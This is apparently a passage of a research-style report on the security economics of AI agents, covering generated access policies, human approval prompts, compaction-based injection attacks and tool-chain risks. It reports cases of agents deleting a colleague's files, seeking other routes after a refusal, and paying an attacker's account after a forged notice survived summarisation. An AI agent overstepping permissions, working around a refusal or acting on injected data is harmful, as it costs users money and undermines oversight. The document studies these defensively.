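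Other studies give the model the easier job of translating a written access rule into code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested this on 372 rules. A model working in one step produced a fully correct policy for fewer than one in six, usually because it produced no working policy. A system that divided the work into stages did much better. Of the 77 policies that both methods managed to write, five needed an ownership condition. The one-step model included it in two of them, and the staged system included it in all five. A missing ownership condition also let a coding agent delete a colleague's files.

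*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) reports better figures. Of 389 policies, 371 compiled. Of those, 98.9% passed tests of what they should block, and 82.2% passed tests of what they should allow. The paper attributes most of the failures to the tests. But a language model also wrote the tests, so the same misreading could appear in both a policy and its test and go unnoticed.

*SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. In the paper's own evaluation, SkillScope identified about 93% of the actions that exceeded what a task needed, and about 93% of its warnings were correct. This is encouraging, but a new request from a manager can't be analyzed beforehand the way a skill's code can.

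Some rules are also hard to enforce even when they are clearly written. Developers often put security instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of these instructions match one of the product's built-in permission controls. An automated count gave 16.6%, but when people checked a sample, only about a third of the matches were right, so the true share is probably much lower. A permission rule can block a command or a file path, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect what the agent is committing.

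### Checking a policy against the request

If generated policies contain errors, a firm would like to check each one before the agent starts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the standard that a policy should meet. The request and the policy must agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach:

the policy permits action *a* in situation *s* ⇔ the request permits action *a* in situation *s*

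Software can evaluate the left side because a policy has an exact meaning, which is also why Progent's solver can compare two policies. The right side has no exact meaning until somebody interprets the request. A program that decided whether "overdue" covers a disputed invoice would be interpreting the manager's words, and it could make the same mistake as the model that wrote the policy. Agreement between two models would be some evidence that the policy is right, but not proof.

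The paper therefore suggests three less ambitious approaches, all of which it treats as open research problems. Developers could define the terms that requests depend on, such as which data is sensitive and which websites the firm trusts. They could restrict how people phrase requests and rules, which would make comparisons more reliable. They could also try to limit how far a generated policy may depart from the request.

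Software could check most of the invoice agent's policy if the manager chose "overdue" from a menu and the firm had defined it as unpaid after the due date in the supplier record. But each such restriction makes the agent less general, and an agent that accepts only requests assembled from menus is close to a collection of workflows.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that nobody can verify a user's intent, because no independent record of it exists. It criticises the name of "Verifiable Intent", a standard from Mastercard and Google, for implying that intent can be verified. Software can verify that a payment is below a limit, but it can only estimate whether the user wanted that payment. The paper proposes that systems show the user this estimate and its confidence level.

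### Three positions on changing rules

Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, take three positions on how to build general-purpose agents.

They first argue that an agent's plans and rules must be able to change during a task. A developer might ask an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing, and the agent might discover which log file holds the evidence only after it starts investigating. Nobody could have listed that file in the initial policy. A single fixed rule for every task can also be both too strict and too loose. For example, CaMeL's payment rule blocks payment to a supplier's real account if the account details come from an email, but allows payment of an inflated amount.

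Their second position is that some security decisions require a language model, but the system should tightly limit what that model sees and decides. In one proposal, the agent's model writes out each instruction it intends to follow, and ordinary software traces where the wording came from. If it came from an outside source, the software blocks the instruction or checks with the user. In another proposal, a model writes a small program to check a tool's result. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of a table and ignore the surrounding text.

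Xiang and colleagues' third position is that people must settle truly ambiguous requests. Even a perfect model can't determine which emails a particular user considers "urgent". They suggest asking users such questions at the start, so that the agent interrupts them less later.

The first position is convincing because agents with fixed plans did badly on Li and colleagues' benchmark. The second is a proposal without measured results. It would reduce an attacker's influence, but the model might still approve a plausible change for the wrong reason. The third depends on how well people make these decisions.

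### How well people review requests

The available evidence suggests that asking users to approve commands is a weak safeguard. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands. But in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, most of the 1,053 paid testers let them through. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

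Anthropic published these figures when it was replacing such prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to show that people do badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, a control that catches at best 17% of dangerous commands is weak, and showing fewer prompts won't be enough to fix it.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks off, which avoids the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever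 code that file contains.

Standing rules could spare people from answering the same question repeatedly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some reviewed every action, some answered only when a model referred an action to them, and some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

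| Method | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who reviewed every action, but they blocked fewer unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had personally approved 133.

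Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action outside the original request as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. A user who agrees to such a call has extended the task. Approvals of other actions, such as reading private messages, are harder to explain this way. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, so the assignment to groups wasn't fully random.

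An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. Progent's default response to a blocked call even tells the agent to try other tools or arguments.

People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they approve actions one at a time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than security, but they suggest that people read the plans. Before paying anything, the invoice agent could show the manager a list, such as 14 invoices totalling $31,200, with two disputed ones left out. The manager could then correct the agent if it had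 misinterpreted "overdue" or "this month's", without answering 14 separate prompts.

A list approved at the start doesn't cover what happens afterwards. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each new request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect. A reviewer who would accept one payment of $4,900 might stop on seeing that it was the tenth that night.

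### When an agent condenses its context

A policy can also go wrong because the system loses track of who said what. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches this limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction.

In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. A system that derives permissions from the user's latest message would therefore treat the summary as the user's request, including anything in it that came from an attacker.

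Fei and colleagues demonstrated this with Progent. In Progent's standard set-up, the first request determines the policy for the whole session, and the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. When they had Progent write a new policy for each request, the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60. They used this more practical version for the attacks.

In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's bank account and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and listed a different account. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while the policy written from the user's own messages never did. When an agent ran under the summary-based policies, it sent the money to the attacker in 33 of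 80 runs.

A better summary wouldn't fully solve this. Recent models usually flagged injected instructions when they summarised them, but they rarely flagged a false account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any system that sees only text. Let *p*(real) be the chance that the system accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

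*p*(real) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV

where TV is the total variation distance, the same measure that Pant and colleagues used for trusted and untrusted text. If forged notices look exactly like real ones, TV is 0, and the system must accept both equally often.

The remedy is to let the agent read the summary but give the policy writer only the user's own messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and copies the messages unchanged through every compaction. If any message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, seven attacks succeeded without this protection and none succeeded with it while the agent read the summary. OpenAI adopted a simpler version in October 2026, when Codex's reviewer began attributing summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

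This protects only what the user states. If the manager asks the agent to pay whatever account appears on an invoice, the user's messages don't contain the account number, and the firm still needs a trusted source for it, such as its vendor database.

### What would show that generated rules are reliable enough

A convincing test would use real requests from employees that the system's developers had never seen. People who know the work would decide which actions each request needs and which it rules out. Researchers would then measure how often the system blocks needed actions and how often it allows prohibited ones, as Sharma and colleagues do, because a system can easily avoid one error by making the other. The test would also need tasks that force the agent to change its plan, sessions long enough to trigger compaction, and attackers who adapt to the system. If people approve expansions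 of the agent's permissions, the test should include their mistakes.

Measuring how often a system writes harmful policies would take a much larger test than current benchmarks provide. If a system makes no harmful error in *n* independent requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on AgentDojo's 97 tasks would therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a harmful error, and even then a firm whose employees make 1,000 requests a month could see one harmful policy a month. That might be acceptable where the payment service caps the loss at $20,000, but not where the agent can send out customer records.

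The test should also have several people judge each request independently. If two accounts managers disagree about whether "this month's overdue invoices" includes a disputed invoice, no system can agree with both. A good system would recognise these cases and ask what was meant. The share of requests on which experienced colleagues disagree gives a rough estimate of how often it would need to ask.

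## How the cost grows with the number of workflows

Software can't yet write reliable security rules for every new request, so a firm that wants dependable limits has to work them out one task at a time. It can easily afford this for an invoice agent that saves $96,000 a year. Whether it can afford this for hundreds of smaller jobs depends on how much of the security work it can do once for all of them.

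### An annual cost model

A simple model for a firm with *N* workflows is

C(*N*) = *F* + *N*(*a* + *m* × *r* + *h* + *l*)

*F* is the yearly cost of the shared platform, such as the tool gateway, the identity system and the logs. The other terms are averages for one workflow:

- *a* is the cost of the first review, spread over the years the workflow runs.
- *m* is the number of material changes in a year, and *r* is the cost of reviewing one of them.
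- *h* is the cost of approvals and of legitimate work that the controls wrongly block.
- *l* is the expected loss from attacks and mistakes that get past the controls.

In this illustrative example, the platform costs $500,000 a year. A first review takes 120 hours at $100 an hour, and spreading that cost over the workflow's three-year life makes *a* $4,000 a year. Three changes a year, at 20 hours each, add $6,000. With $7,000 for *h* and $3,000 for *l*, each workflow costs $20,000 a year on top of the platform.

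| Workflows | Platform | All other costs | Total | Cost per workflow | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0.7 million | $70,000 | 0.6 |
| 100 | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $25,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 | $0.5 million | $20 million | $20.5 million | $20,500 | 59 |

As more workflows share the platform, its cost per workflow falls from $50,000 to $500, with most of the savings coming early. But the average total cost per workflow can never fall below $20,000, and beyond about a hundred workflows the total grows almost in proportion to their number. Only reducing the costs that each workflow adds would slow this growth.

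A firm with few agents may not be able to cover *F*. An agent like the invoice agent leaves $76,000 a year towards the platform after covering its own $20,000, so the firm needs seven of them. It may be able to start more cheaply with security tools it already has. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. But agents' identities, the data flowing through them and the software connecting them to tools were the least likely to have dedicated controls. A low *F* may therefore mean that the firm has left something unprotected, which would raise *l*.

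In this example, re-reviews cost more than first reviews. OpenAI advises firms to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a new execution environment. A new version of a shared model could also affect every workflow at once. Re-reviewing 1,000 workflows once would take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million. Skipping the re-reviews would be risky, because Sharma and colleagues found that a new model can change what a permission system allows.

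### Approvals can cost more than reviews

A firm reviews a workflow a few times a year, but it may have to approve actions every day. Human approval was also the most widely used safeguard for AI, at 75%, in *The Governance Gap*, a survey of 252 technical decision makers by the investment firm Georgian.

The best evidence on how much human attention an agent might need comes from purchasing. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) analysed a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. It used what employees had done before to work out which steps an agent could take without a person. Its rule sends a step to a person if the firm has had fewer than 50 similar situations, if a lot of money is involved, or if the next step is too hard to predict. It measures unpredictability in bits, where two bits is equivalent to having four equally likely next steps.

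With a limit of two bits, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could do so from start to finish. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. A purchase has about six recorded steps on average, and one difficult step is enough to require a person. A firm that automates three-quarters of the steps may therefore still need staff for half the cases.

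Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent on the most recent fifth of the purchases. At the two-bit limit, it needed 2.26 human decisions per purchase. If each decision takes three minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour, a firm handling 12,000 purchases a year would spend about $54,000 a year on these decisions. That is nearly eight times the $7,000 assumed for *h*, and more than half of what the invoice agent saves.

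The estimate is probably too high for a good agent, because the simulated agent always took the most common next step, while a language model could read the invoice and the correspondence. The estimate also covers the whole purchasing process, of which paying invoices is only one part. Even so, it shows that *h* depends on the number of cases as well as the number of workflows, so a workflow with many cases can cost far more than one with few.

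Reducing approvals lowers *h* but usually raises *l*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a conceptual model of this choice, published in 2026. Suppose reviewing an action costs *c*, an isolated unreviewed action causes expected harm *d*, and errors spread through later unreviewed actions at a rate *β*. When *d* is less than *c*, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

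(*c* − *d*) ÷ (2 × *β* × *d*)

up to a maximum of 100%. With *β* at 1.5, the firm should leave 78% unreviewed if the harm is 30% of the review cost, but only 8% if it is 80%. If the harm exceeds the review cost, it should review everything. The model assumes that reviewers catch the errors, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests they often don't.

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring the trade-off for each workflow. The method tests an agent on representative cases, searches for the cheapest oversight rule that meets a reliability target, and confirms the result on held-out cases. This could reduce *h*, but someone has to collect and judge the cases, which adds to *a*.

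Reviewers also have limited time. One who can handle 100 requests a day and receives 110 will be two days behind after 20 days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, tracking how long requests wait, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue grows. It also recommends comparing what reviewers catch under normal pressure with what they catch when they have plenty of time. Otherwise a firm could keep its measured *h* low by letting tired staff approve everything.

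### Why combinations of tools grow faster

The model so far treats each workflow as separate and leaves out dangerous combinations of tools. The number of possible pairs among *n* tools is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 40 make 780, so doubling the tools roughly quadruples the pairs.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combinations in 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. Its system used a language model to propose possible flaws and ordinary software to screen them. Of the system's 27,123 reports, 31% involved a chain of tools. The researchers checked 150 reports by hand, 20 of which involved chains, and confirmed 19 of those 20. When they tested the final tool in each of the 19 chains without the earlier steps, it never caused the harm. The 31% is a share of the system's reports, so it doesn't show what proportion of servers have this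 problem.

These servers had about nine tools each, or 36 pairs per server. A firm that connected five of them to one agent would have 45 tools and 990 pairs, but reviewing each server separately would cover only 180 of those pairs. Zha and colleagues analysed chains within single servers, so their system would not find problems in the other 810.

A firm can avoid checking every pair of tools by sorting the tools by their effects. It might use four classes: tools that read outside content, read private data, change the firm's records, or send information or money outside. Four classes form six pairs of different classes, so the firm can write one rule for each pair. For example, an agent that has read private data might need approval before it sends anything outside. If 40 tools are split evenly between the classes, the six rules cover 600 of the 780 pairs of tools. The other 180 pairs are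 within a class, and the firm needs either four more rules for them or a good reason to think they are harmless.

Tools in the same class can still do harm together. A tool that adds suppliers and one that creates purchase orders both change records, and an agent with both could invent a supplier and create an order to pay it. Grouping is safe only if a class's rule works even for its most powerful tool and if software outside the model confines each tool to the effects of its class. A tool that runs arbitrary commands can have all four effects, so it belongs in every class. The firm also has to reclassify a tool when an update gives it a new action. Because a chain may have more than two steps, the firm has to track data through intermediate files as well.

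*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) suggests that software can do much of the sorting. It examined 12,230 MCP tools for three capabilities that attackers could combine to expose private data. A language model flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky, and tests confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools examined, had at least one of the capabilities in an exploitable form. The model missed about one in 50 of the tools it should have flagged (98% recall). That makes it useful for a first pass, but one missed tool that sends data outside the organization could defeat the rule for its class.

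Workflows can also combine, like the invoice and reporting agents that shared a vendor database. Suppose 1% of pairs of workflows share data and each of these pairs costs $500 a year to check. The checks would add about $25,000 a year at 100 workflows and $2.5 million at 1,000. They would cost more than the linear per-workflow costs only above around 8,000 workflows, so for most firms the linear costs would become a problem first.

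In *Elusive threats, elastic defense*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, IBM's CISO, Koos Lodewijkx, warns of an "exponential risk curve" as firms add AI integrations. The number of pairs of tools grows quadratically, which is much slower. The number of possible sets of tools grows exponentially, and 20 tools make more than a million sets, but a firm with sound rules for each class of tools doesn't need to review them all.

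### What firms report about time, money and losses

Published figures on reviews mostly measure waiting time. For *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet interviewed 17 leaders at a financial company they call FinCo. Their research centre at MIT receives funding from member companies. At FinCo, regional committees met monthly to review low- and medium-risk AI projects, and a corporate committee met quarterly to review high-risk ones. A low-risk agent prototype with no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools.

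Enterprise Management Associates surveyed IT and security leaders for Protegrity, which sells data protection. Security or compliance reviews had delayed an AI project at 82.9% of organisations, according to *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026). More than two-thirds of the delayed projects stalled for at least a month, and nearly 30% for four months or more. The article gives no sample size. *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays*, a survey of 200 CISOs and chief technology officers by the networking vendor NetFoundry, found that network and firewall changes for AI took eight days on average.

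A six-month wait might involve only a few hours of review, so these figures can't provide a value for *a*. But the invoice agent saves $8,000 a month, so a six-month wait would still cost the firm $48,000 in lost savings, four times as much as the first review in the example.

Spending surveys are no more precise. IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which jointly sell AI security services, surveyed 1,000 executives at companies with average revenue of about $17 billion. They project that annual spending on securing AI will rise by 55% by 2028. If the number of AI workflows doubled over the same period, spending per workflow would fall by more than a fifth. The survey also found that security concerns had led firms to cancel, postpone or fail to scale 25% of AI initiatives in a year. That figure combines three different outcomes and doesn't isolate the cost of security. Gartner's 2025 forecast, which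 Pal and Bhattacharya cite, also doesn't isolate the cost of security. Gartner predicted that firms would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls.

Losses are just as hard to estimate. The agent security company Zenity commissioned a survey from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in which 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. To calculate *l*, a firm would also need the cost of each incident and the number of workflows in use. Many firms don't know how many workflows they have. Another survey by the Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about.

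Insurance can turn part of an uncertain loss into a known premium. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that separate AI liability policies cover between $2 million and $50 million. Premiums range from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand, too wide a range to estimate the cost of insuring an invoice agent.

Existing insurance may cover less than a firm expects. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that insurers have begun adding exclusions and lower limits for AI losses to cyber, professional and directors' policies. The law firm Fenwick says some insurers are declining AI risks or raising premiums. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, advises firms to ask whether their policy covers a loss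 that their own AI causes without any attacker, as happened at PocketOS, and which security records affect the price. If good records lower the premium, the savings offset part of the cost of reviews.

None of these sources reports the hours or money a firm spends per agent review, the number of security staff it needs per agent, or how its costs change as it adds workflows. A useful study would follow several firms for a few years and record each term for each workflow, including the time employees spend on approvals and the legitimate work that controls block. It would need to account for the order in which firms automate. If they start with the easiest workflows, the later ones will cost more even if reviewers become more efficient.

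Some of this data could come from accounting systems. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) proposes using the same agent identity in a firm's own records and its providers' bills, so that the firm can assign costs to individual transactions. It would still have to record its reviewers' hours separately.

### Lowering the cost of each workflow

The most promising savings come from reviewing a type of workflow once and then checking only what differs in each new workflow of that type. For example, a template for paying bills could fix the tools, the payment limits and the logging. A department that wanted to pay electricity bills would fill in the suppliers and amounts, and the reviewer would check only those.

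Firms already sort projects this way. Markovic describes a decision tree that the Brazilian bank Bradesco uses to classify projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers determines the risk level and controls. If each question has two possible answers, there are only eight combinations, however many projects the bank has. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe another company, in a highly regulated industry, that reserves full committee review for high-risk projects. Medium-risk projects use platforms with controls already set, and low-risk ones go ahead with approved tools. The company later checks whether a project's risk has risen above its assigned level.

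Suppose that 60% of workflows now need only a $500 check, 25% need a $3,600 review and 15% need the full $12,000. The average first review falls to $3,000, which reduces *a* to $1,000 a year.

Automatic tests could also reduce the cost of re-reviews. After a model update, software could rerun a workflow's old cases and known attacks and send a person only the results that changed. Automatic policies could reduce the number of approvals by allowing low-risk actions that the firm can reverse. Oso sells such policies and enforces them on the network, so one policy applies to every agent. It supplies rules for common tools, but customers have to extend the rules for unusual tools, so some work remains for each workflow.

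If these measures reduced *r* to $500 and *h* to $3,000, each workflow would cost $8,500 instead of $20,000. Building and maintaining the measures might double the platform's cost to $1 million.

| Workflows | Original total | Total with templates and automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.7 million | $1.1 million |
| 100 | $2.5 million | $1.9 million |
| 1,000 | $20.5 million | $9.5 million |

The investment pays for itself at 44 or more workflows. The cost still grows linearly with the number of workflows, and expected losses alone come to $3 million at 1,000 workflows. Templates could make losses more correlated, because a mistake in one template would affect every workflow that uses it.

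AI could reduce the work in both kinds of review, but people still have to check the results. Analysts confirmed 83% of the sampled reports from Zha and colleagues' system, a good rate for an automated scanner. Checking all 27,123 reports at half an hour each would take about 13,600 hours, or a year's work for eight people. The confirmation rate also doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed.

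*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that building checks into an agent's execution is more efficient than adding separate layers of monitoring. It says that *k* layers need *k* times as much computing for the same activity. But under both approaches, computing grows linearly with activity, and so little is needed that saving people's time matters much more. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) measured about 10 milliseconds of checking in a run that took about a minute.

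### The valuable few and the long tail

A workflow is worth securing if it saves more than it adds to the firm's costs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 possible workflows. Each of the first ten saves $96,000 a year, like the invoice agent, each of the next 90 saves $30,000, and each of the other 900 saves $4,000.

The first 100 workflows save $3.66 million and cost $2.5 million, at $20,000 each plus the platform. The other 900 would save $3.6 million but cost another $18 million, or $7.65 million with templates and automation. The firm should secure them only if it can get the cost of each one below $4,000.

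The costs also vary. An agent that sorts public documents into folders may save only $4,000, but it needs little review and can't cause much loss. An agent that saves $30,000 may not be worth having if its tools change every month, because twelve re-reviews at $2,000 each would cost $24,000. The best candidates are busy, stable workflows where software can check the result and cap the loss.

The tail still contains about half of the possible savings. This is the economic case for a general-purpose agent, which could do all 900 jobs without 900 separate reviews.

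### When the tasks can't be counted in advance

The model needs a different unit for a general-purpose agent, because *N* has no definite value. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that an agent able to run code may have an unlimited range of behaviour. A firm can count requests instead:

C(*Q*) = *F* + *Q*(*e* × *v* + *p* × *L*)

*Q* is the number of requests in a year, *e* the share that need a person's decision, *v* the cost of each decision, *p* the chance of a harmful error, and *L* the loss it causes. The number of different kinds of task no longer affects the cost, so a request for a new kind of task costs no more than another request for a familiar one.

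Suppose the 900 small jobs produce 200,000 requests a year, and the general-purpose agent saves $18 on each. A platform for the agent costs another $1 million. One request in ten needs a decision that costs $5, and one in 10,000 causes a $20,000 loss, the most that the payment service allows in a day. These costs total $1.5 million, well below the $3.6 million that the agent saves.

But suppose that one request in 100,000 also exposes customer records, at a cost of $5 million each time. This would happen about twice a year and add $10 million to the firm's annual costs. To break even, the firm would have to keep such leaks below about one in 476,000 requests. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 1.4 million requests without a leak, or seven years of use, to demonstrate that rate. The firm can solve this problem much sooner by giving the general-purpose agent no access to customer records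 and handling the jobs that need them in separate workflows.

### Four cost curves

A ban costs little to administer, but the firm gives up the savings. These lost savings rise steeply over the first, most valuable workflows and then more slowly. In the example, the firm loses $0.96 million on the first ten workflows, $3.66 million on the first hundred and $7.26 million on all thousand, not counting any harm from hidden agents.

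A firm that relies on a resistant model avoids most reviews, so its costs start low and consist mainly of expected losses. These losses grow with the number of agents and their exposure, and may occur at the same time if the agents share a model. A general security design requires a more expensive platform at the start. Its costs then rise with the number of requests and depend heavily on how often the generated rules are wrong. If the firm secures each workflow separately, costs rise linearly with the number of workflows, as in the original cost model.

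The table combines security costs with lost savings for the firm with 1,000 possible workflows.

| Choice | Security cost and losses | Savings given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all agents | $0 | $7.3 million | $7.3 million |
| Secure all 1,000 workflows separately | $20.5 million | $0 | $20.5 million |
| Secure the best 100 and refuse the rest | $2.5 million | $3.6 million | $6.1 million |
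| Secure the best 100 and use a general-purpose agent without customer records for the rest | $4.0 million | $0 | $4.0 million |
| The same, but with access to customer records and two leaks a year | $14.0 million | $0 | $14.0 million |

The fourth choice assumes that none of the 900 small jobs needs customer records. If some do, the firm has to secure those jobs separately or give up the savings from them.

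If the firm relied on a resistant model for everything and spent nothing else on security, expected losses would have to average as little as $4,000 per workflow to match that $4.0 million. Without a daily payment limit, the invoice agent had an expected loss of $25,000 a year even on the most favourable test. Low-risk workflows would lower the average, but a few agents with access to payments or customer data could easily raise it by more.
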